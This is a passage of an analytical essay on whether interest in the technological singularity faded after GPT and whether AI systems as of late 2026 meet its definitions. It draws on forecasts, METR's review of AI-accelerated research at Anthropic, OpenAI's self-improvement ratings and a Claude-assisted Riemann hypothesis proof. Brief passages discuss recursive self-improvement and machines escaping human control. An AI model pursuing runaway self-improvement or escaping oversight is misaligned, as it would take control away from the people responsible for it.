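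Even a real fall in an article's views would need to be compared with trends for other articles. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews* reported that many already popular pages were losing views and that different kinds of pages had peaked at different times. A drop for one article may therefore have nothing to do with its subject. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* is the longer edition of that analysis.

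The longest series on news stories also covers AI as a whole. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measures the share of each year's articles, from 1986 to 2016, that contained a paragraph relevant to AI, based on ratings by paid readers. The share was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Vinge gave his best-known talk on the singularity only two years before that low point, so coverage of AI is a poor guide to work on the singularity. The series also ends two years before GPT-1.

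A count of research papers with "singularity" in the title would miss those that discuss the idea in other words. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) has "superintelligence" in its title instead, but its references include Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, Vinge's talk, Kurzweil's book and Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity*.

### The word before ChatGPT

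Without a good data series, the best evidence is a record of dated events. It starts with a high point around 2009, when Kurzweil announced Singularity University, a Google-backed training organisation in Silicon Valley. KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* described his 2005 book as becoming "something of a cult sensation". The paperback ranked 1,494th on Amazon, about level with *The Great Gatsby*, and several documentaries were on the way. The university charged $25,000 for a nine-week summer course and $12,000 for a three-day one.

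The Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University. The institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it now had a large enough community to recruit from, would spend much more of its money on research, and would change its name.

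The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would not confuse the institute with the university. Researchers had also said in its market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

The institute gave up the word partly because another organisation wanted to keep using it, so the change is weaker evidence of embarrassment than it first appears. Supporters also kept donating after they learned that a change of name was coming. Muehlhauser (2013) reported in *March Newsletter* that the winter fundraiser, which ran from 6 December to 20 January, had raised $230,000 against a target of $115,000. But the institute cut back its public work. Michael Anissimov, who had helped build up the Summit and handled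 public communications, left in January because of the sale and the new communications strategy.

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" more deliberately. Near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained that people used it in too many different senses and that it had taken on a utopian, almost religious tone. Most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he preferred more exact terms. Attention to the idea was growing even as Bostrom, one of its leading writers, dropped the word. His book was still about machines far beyond human ability, and it reached a much larger audience than most academic work on the subject. Fisher and Severini note that it became a *New York Times* bestseller, that the *New Yorker* profiled Bostrom in 2015, and that Altman, Musk and Bill Gates endorsed the book.

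Other scholars kept using the term. Shanahan's book came out in 2015. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reviewed a dispute over whether the debate was legitimate, and concluded that careful accounts of the singularity share the elements of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The philosopher Margaret Boden devoted the last chapter of her 2018 introduction to AI to the singularity, mostly to criticise it. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) wrote that people were discussing the subject "rather actively". He was partly writing about acceleration across all of history, a broader subject than Good's machines, so even a count limited to futurists would mix several meanings. A volume of essays on the "21st century singularity" followed in 2020.

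Some public figures also kept using the word "singularity". Marcus traces Musk's remarks about it back to 2017 and doesn't see why Altman's remark in July 2026 was news, since Musk had been saying the same thing for years.

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* described fading interest in AGI rather than in the singularity. It quoted the investor Peter Thiel as saying that Elon Musk had stopped talking about AGI and that Google co-founder Larry Page was "off to Fiji" and seemed to be working on it less hard. Thiel called Musk a weathervane for the spirit of the times. The article also quoted scientists who doubted that AGI was close or even possible. Thiel's remarks about two acquaintances are weak evidence of a general mood, and the article doesn't measure how often people used either term.

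### Whether GPT could have caused a decline

GPT could not have been the original cause, because the institute changed its name five years before GPT-1 came out and Bostrom's book appeared eight years before ChatGPT.

Press reports from 2023 suggest that public interest in the singularity rose after ChatGPT's release. This weakens the argument that interest faded in two stages, with experts dropping the word in 2013 for their own reasons and the public dropping it after 2022, when ChatGPT gave them something more concrete to talk about. The two groups could have lost interest at different times, since a few researchers in California and Oxford need not share the habits of newspaper readers, but the 2023 reports are evidence against the second decline.

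The reasons people gave for losing interest before ChatGPT also don't support the view that GPT made the idea of the singularity unnecessary by showing how capable machines had become. In 2021, when GPT-3 was already more than a year old, The Next Web reported worries that machines with human-like intelligence were still a long way off and that another "AI winter", a period of disappointment and reduced funding, might be coming. The article attributed whatever loss of enthusiasm Thiel had noticed to slow progress.

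GPT may still have affected which words people chose. Once a chatbot could converse on almost any subject, journalists had more reason to write about general intelligence, and AI companies themselves used the term "AGI". This would explain a change in vocabulary, but it would not show that people had stopped caring about machines that surpass humans.

### The returns of 2023 and 2026

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* reported that the singularity was "having a new moment as AI upends business and society" and that Silicon Valley thinkers and entrepreneurs were obsessing about it. The article linked the renewed interest to recent advances in generative AI. It also observed that debate about the singularity comes in waves, which describes the record better than steady decline does.

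About three weeks of news is too little to show a trend, and Axios gave no figures. A second sign came on 4 July, when *AI singularity* (Black, 2023) explained the history of the term to readers of the technology site Cybernews. Editors usually publish an explainer when they expect readers to have seen a word but not know what it means.

The idea also got attention under other names. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini describe how the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded in less than two weeks with proposals for governing AI worldwide. People can fear extinction from AI without expecting an intelligence explosion, so the statement isn't direct evidence of interest in the singularity. But it concerned machines powerful enough to escape human control, which had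 worried Vinge thirty years earlier.

Interest in the singularity returned a second time in 2026, more strongly than the first. Some of this interest came before the executives' best-known remarks of that summer. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen wrote that "Everyone in San Francisco is talking about the singularity", at dinner parties and in coffee shops, but that nobody had a date for it. Pedersen then fitted curves to five measures of AI progress to calculate one. On 3 July, *The Technological Singularity as Story* (Last, 2026) advertised a two-month online course called Singularity Summer.

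Most of the press coverage followed Altman's podcast remark of 25 July. On 29 July, the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru published *Что такое технологическая сингулярность и почему о ней снова заговорили* ("What the technological singularity is and why people are talking about it again", 2026). The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), published on 31 July, concluded that we are not. On 7 August, Manorama News covered the question in Malayalam, a language of southern India, in *പുതിയ AI യുഗത്തിന് തുടക്കമായോ?* (2026). Later that month, The Week collected the arguments for and against.

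The coverage continued into the autumn. On 19 October the Australian economist John Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he said the book had anticipated nearly all the claims people had made recently. Musk's announcement in November that superintelligence had arrived also made the news.

These stories show that the word was back in general use in at least three languages. They don't show how much interest had grown, because a search for articles about the singularity will find some in any year, and nobody has published the same search for 2012 or 2019. The stories also overlap. Riemer and Peter, whose objections The Week quoted, work at the University of Sydney, which published its own article on the same subject. A count would include both articles as separate signs of interest, though both began with one sentence on a podcast.

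Many of the writers were also hostile to the idea. Quiggin's subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always twenty years away. Such hostility is compatible with a revival of interest, because people rarely bother to refute an idea that nobody is discussing. But it means that attention to the singularity needs to be measured separately from belief in it.

### A dip in the word

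The most defensible claim is the narrower one that use of "singularity" dipped after about 2013 and that "AGI" and "superintelligence" replaced it in much of the discussion. The institute's new name, Bostrom's book and the movement's fall from fashion all support this. Fisher and Severini add that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to distance himself from the movement in his 2023 book but, in their view, relied on many of the same assumptions about exponential growth.

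The claim that interest in the singularity has faded is plausible for specialists who worried about the risks of AI. Philosophers and historians kept using the word, so the claim does not hold for scholars in general. The record before 2023 is too thin to show whether public interest dipped.

"AGI" was not a stable replacement either. According to The Next Web, it was losing its appeal in 2021, and some executives turned against it in 2025. By autumn 2026, people were using "superintelligence" to discuss some of the same ideas. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, predicted such AI might be only 12 to 18 months away. He said AI was already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways, though its abilities were still uneven. A count of mentions of "singularity" or "AGI" alone would miss this discussion.

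The word "singularity" may have become less common between 2013 and 2022, but any decline had ended by 2026. The word returned to the headlines twice after ChatGPT's release, which counts against the claim that it has faded since GPT.

Organised activity is harder to judge. The Summit passed to new owners, and an online philosophy course is much smaller than a yearly conference. But MIRI, the institute that had run the Summit, continued to receive money. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that by July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and nearly $900,000 and over $670,000 from two other sources. These totals cover several years, so they don't show whether yearly funding was rising or falling. A search for organisations with "singularity" in their names would miss MIRI, even though it was one of the main groups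 working on the idea.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could test the claim that interest has faded with one large archive of news, books and papers that runs from 2005, the year of Kurzweil's book, to at least 2027. They would count uses of "technological singularity" and check a sample of the other uses of "singularity" by hand to exclude those about black holes or mathematics.

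Anyone measuring interest in the singularity by counting stories would also have to compare the counts with two totals, the number of stories in the archive and the number about AI. Suppose an archive held 200 stories about the singularity in 2012, among 10,000 about AI, and 600 in 2026, among 100,000 about AI. The number of stories about the singularity would have tripled, while their share of AI coverage fell from 2 percent to 0.6 percent. If the archive had stayed the same size, it would be wrong to say that interest had faded, because readers would be seeing three times as much about the singularity. The singularity would still have become a smaller part of the conversation about AI.

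| What may have faded | Data needed | Result that would support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word | Yearly counts in news, books and papers, with other meanings removed | A lower share of all publications after 2022 than before 2018 |
| Attention to the idea | A sample of articles that readers label for whether they discuss machines far beyond human ability, whatever the wording | A falling share of all articles |
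| Organised activity | Yearly funding, staff and conference attendance, following organisations through changes of name | A lasting fall in the totals after inflation |

Testing whether GPT caused any decline would require monthly figures. If GPT was the cause, the decline should begin or steepen after GPT-3 in 2020 or ChatGPT in November 2022, and it should not appear equally in other futurist terms that language models did not replace, such as "nanotechnology". The figures would also have to continue well past November 2026. If they ended then, they would stop near the peak of the latest wave and could not show whether people kept using the word once the executives' remarks were no longer news.

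## Whether current systems meet any of the definitions

As of early December 2026, the public evidence does not show that AI has met any of the main definitions of the singularity, though AI is much closer to meeting some than others. AI systems outperform most people on many tests and have probably sped up AI research at one leading company, but the wider economy is still growing at an ordinary pace. Much of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies that sell the systems, and outsiders can check little of it.

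### Human parity

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling which was which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested this with GPT-style models. Each questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Random guessing would pick the program half the time.

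In a short Turing test, questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73 percent of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent. But GPT-4.5 and Llama had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang. Without them, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36 percent. The instructions changed how the model talked but not its abilities, so a short test like this mostly measures how well a program can imitate casual chat. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test requires two-hour conversations, which are much harder to pass through conversational style alone.

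Unfamiliar games are a better test of general ability. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, a system enters a game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve nearly all the environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains why OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has two scores. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Foundation's standard set-up, which deletes the model's internal reasoning after every move so that models from different companies can be compared on equal terms. It scored 99.9 percent in a set-up that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

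The 99.9 percent score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they have just tried, and the 62.7 percent score is arguably fairer for comparing it with other models. With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used about half as many moves as the baseline per level on average, but that the higher score relied on special software that OpenAI's rivals can't use.

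The Foundation declined to treat either score as proof of AGI, because its environments are closed and follow fixed rules. A player can try something, see exactly what happens and try again, which someone negotiating a contract or treating a patient usually can't do.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier. The scores OpenAI published with the model are less impressive by the standard of the company's own charter, which concerns economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on a test of automating work that takes many steps. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November announcement of its next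 models, claims a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, which would bring the score to about 64.5 percent.

AI agents still struggle with long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's staff use AI agents, estimates that agents complete 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

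Models have also failed at questions that almost anyone could answer. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer in Sri Lanka who told several chatbots he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Newer models may well get this right, but nobody had predicted that systems good enough for the International Mathematical Olympiad would get it wrong. Machines still lag behind people at physical work, as in LeCun's driving example.

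To demonstrate parity convincingly, researchers would draw a large random sample of office jobs and have a single system do each one for several months, learning it as a new employee does. If the system did about as well as competent workers in nearly all of the jobs, it would meet the definition. It would count against parity if the system kept failing at a substantial share of them, or if employers had to keep a person on each job to catch its mistakes, however high its test scores were.

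### How the definition moves the date

Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades partly because they are about different events. Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In late July 2026 the combined forecast was August 2028.

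A second Metaculus question has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, do well on difficult tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The forecast for this was October 2032, four years later than for the first question. Each question drew between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on the same site, so most of the difference probably comes from the definitions.

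The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, expects it in 2047. The institute surveyed them in April and May, before the release of Astra, and asked different people from those on Metaculus, so the definition does not explain the whole gap.

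*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd with an earlier date than any of these. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and found it plausible that the company's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

| Event | Forecast date | Forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 (plausible, not a median) | Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz |
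| One system passes four fairly narrow tests | August 2028 | Metaculus |
| One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| One system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 or 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters and experts |

These dates can all be right, because AI could do nearly all of one company's research in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher in 2045.

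### Runaway self-improvement

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger during 2026. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the definition as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that, for the first time at the company, other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training.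 But Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's statement that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today".

The table compares the main measures. Only METR's comes from outside the companies, and METR too had to rely on data that Anthropic supplied.

| Measure | Earlier in the year or before | Latest figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
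| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, self-report |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that OpenAI's agents complete | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI, self-report |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that OpenAI's agents complete | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | OpenAI, self-report |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 (October 2026) | METR |

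The average success rates for OpenAI's agents combine very different results for different kinds of work. The agents succeed 79 percent of the time when they monitor a training run, but only 35 percent when they launch one and 25 percent when they write code for the systems that serve models to users. The company also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report. The success rate understates progress if researchers hand over harder jobs each month, but overstates it if they learn which jobs the agents can handle and pick those.

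Estimates of the overall speed-up vary even more. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. OpenAI's question was better. It asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. This suggests they value six people with agents about as much as ten without, which is a gain of about two thirds per person, far less than a factor of 12.

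Counts of code are no more reliable. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than twice the research output per person under standard economic models, if a line of code is still worth as much as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. A line of code written by an AI system may well be wordier or less useful than one written by a person.

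### METR's report on Anthropic

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little danger of catastrophe. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but METR's own investigation, published on 5 November, reached a different result.

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. Their central finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The company had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

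Unreleased models account for part of the disagreement with earlier figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The AI blogger Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump in the spring and an unchanged pace otherwise.

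METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old speed, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR also said the figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

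Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss if the acceleration is real. It also means that a company may be willing to publish less of its evidence for runaway self-improvement as that evidence gets stronger. METR said that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so the company had not been exaggerating its progress to the public.

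Even if METR's figure is exactly right, a doubled pace is not a runaway process. METR compared two periods, which can show that progress is faster now but not that it keeps getting faster. Suppose a company used to gain 1 unit of ability a year. Over the next five years, it gains 10 units if its pace doubles once and stays there, or 62 (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) if its pace doubles every year. It gains 2 units in the first year either way, so that year's gain can't show which path the company is on.

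Cunningham and colleagues judge that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. METR's result is consistent with this, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout and people still supply the most important parts of the work. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. At OpenAI, the researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ones.

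OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, accompanies two models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol, the smaller model, falls below that threshold (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The rating is another self-report, but it is somewhat more believable than a boast because OpenAI was admitting to a danger.

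"High" is far below an intelligence explosion. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a model reached this level if it helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The next level, "Critical", meant full automation of AI research. One sign of it was a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

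That sign would be good evidence of runaway self-improvement if a laboratory showed it while its staff and chips stayed constant, and if each new generation then arrived sooner than the last. It would damage the definition most if a laboratory handed nearly all its research to AI and its progress then stayed steady or slowed. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident.

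### The prediction horizon

If people were approaching a prediction horizon, their forecasts should get steadily worse. Recent forecasts about AI have missed in both directions.

Many expectations about AI progress were too cautious. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained why the international AI safety report published that January already needed an update. Since the start of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Only the top of his range reaches the low end of METR's estimate.

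In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on the length of task an AI system can complete greatly overestimate that length for real research, which is messier than the tasks in a benchmark. These forecasts include *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI research is automated within a few years. Naam compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

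Mowshowitz thinks that METR's report indicates progress is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both writers can be right, because Mowshowitz is discussing the speed of AI research and Naam is discussing the length of tasks. A scenario contains many separate predictions, so anyone judging whether it failed has to specify which one they mean.

Some insiders were also right about the general direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that in spring 2026 Jakub Pachocki predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

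Pachocki's success suggests that many of the surprises had a more ordinary cause, which is that companies keep their work secret. He had seen OpenAI's unreleased work, while the people METR surprised had not seen Anthropic's. Access to such work would remove a horizon created by trade secrets, but more information would not remove the one Vinge described.

A fair test would use forecasts that people registered beforehand on many subjects, including jobs, elections and prices as well as benchmarks. Forecasters usually do better than guesswork for events a year away, and sometimes for events several years away. The definition would be close to being met if that range shrank year after year until even well-informed people could not usefully predict the following year. If forecasts from 2026 about the society of 2031 turn out about as accurate as such forecasts usually are, that will count against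 the definition being met, even if every forecast about benchmarks was wrong. Altman's prediction that people will still love their families and swim in lakes would count as a success, but it would provide little evidence.

### Accelerating change

Several measures suggest that progress in AI is getting faster, though they disagree about how much. METR earlier estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicted that the pace would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once the new training methods behind it made up a large share of spending on computing power.

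OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index shows OpenAI's best models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17 percent higher, and the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

Perplexity, a measure of the first stage of training, shows a different pattern again. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in writing it has not seen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published figures hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those three years, when ChatGPT became a household name, therefore came from later stages of training. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of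 how OpenAI measured perplexity, and the company admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Acceleration seems clearest in revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But he also explains how combined growth can accelerate when no individual company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

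An invented example gives almost the same numbers. One company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it each year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten each year.

| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7 times |

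Neither company changes its growth rate. Their combined total would approach tenfold growth per year and keep that pace only as long as the second company did.

All these figures also concern a single technology. Kurzweil's claim is about technological progress as a whole, and drug research has been slowing down. If AI were speeding up everything, economic growth should eventually rise too, but so far it has not. Thompson accepted in May 2026 that American growth was about average.

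One commenter on Thorstad's paper proposed tenfold economic growth in a decade as a criterion for a singularity. That would require growth of about 26 percent a year, which no large economy has ever sustained for a decade. At 3 percent a year, an economy grows by only about a third in that time. Growth of even 10 percent a year in rich countries for several years, together with faster progress in medicine, energy and materials, would be strong evidence for accelerating change. Ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against it, because a technology's full effects can take decades to appear, as electricity's did. The evidence against it would be much stronger if growth were still ordinary in 2040, after many more years of rapid progress in AI.

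### The Riemann hypothesis and superhuman intelligence

Good and Vinge defined the singularity by machines that surpass people, and the most striking evidence for such machines came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture of 1859 is that all zeros of the zeta function, except those at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

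Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had steered the work towards a promising approach, but admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics in it.

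A Lean proof can mislead people if the code proves a slightly different statement or relies on a hidden, unproven assumption, or if the checking program has a bug. Members of the Lean community looked for all three problems. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof of the classical hypothesis on 21 November, after two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several separately written programs then checked the steps. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

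The proof is therefore very probably correct, and this conclusion doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which had first sold shares to the public the day before the announcement. Formal recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

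The result is harder to interpret because mathematicians learned on the same day of a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the draft is 900 pages long and that experts are still working through it. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Conrad also criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. If Masullo's proof holds, at least one person could solve the problem without AI, though Claude and Alpöge needed only months.

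Even a flawless proof would not show that a system meets any of the definitions. As evidence of human parity, it is one achievement in one field, and an unusually favourable field because a computer can check each step and return any errors to the system. The same model might still do badly at everyday tasks such as planning a wedding. To show runaway self-improvement, someone would need evidence that the ability also produces better AI. It might, since AI research involves a good deal of mathematics, but a theorem about prime numbers does not improve the next model. Accelerating change is a trend, which one result can't show, though the hundreds of open problems that AI has helped solve since September come closer to showing one.

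The proof comes closest to Vinge's idea of the prediction horizon. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime, and OpenAI announced one in October. Nobody could have predicted the steps of the proof, just as nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's moves. But mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so that part of the result surprised no one. Computers also let people check the argument, though no person yet fully understands it, which makes the AI less opaque than the minds Vinge imagined.

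Yudkowsky nonetheless treats the proof as an alarm. He wrote that people had named this theorem in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. A warning sign agreed on beforehand is stronger evidence than one chosen afterwards. But people chose this one when most expected a system that could prove such a theorem to be brilliant at everything else too, and GPT-style models have weakened that expectation.

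To meet Good's definition, a system would have to beat the best specialists across a long list of intellectual fields fixed in advance. The list would have to include work that no computer can grade, such as choosing which research questions are worth years of effort. A system falls short if the best people remain clearly ahead in even one important field. Vinge's wording is looser, and someone could argue that superhuman mathematics already partly meets it. Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than AI agents at judging which ideas are worth trying, though one said he was not at all sure this would stay true for long.
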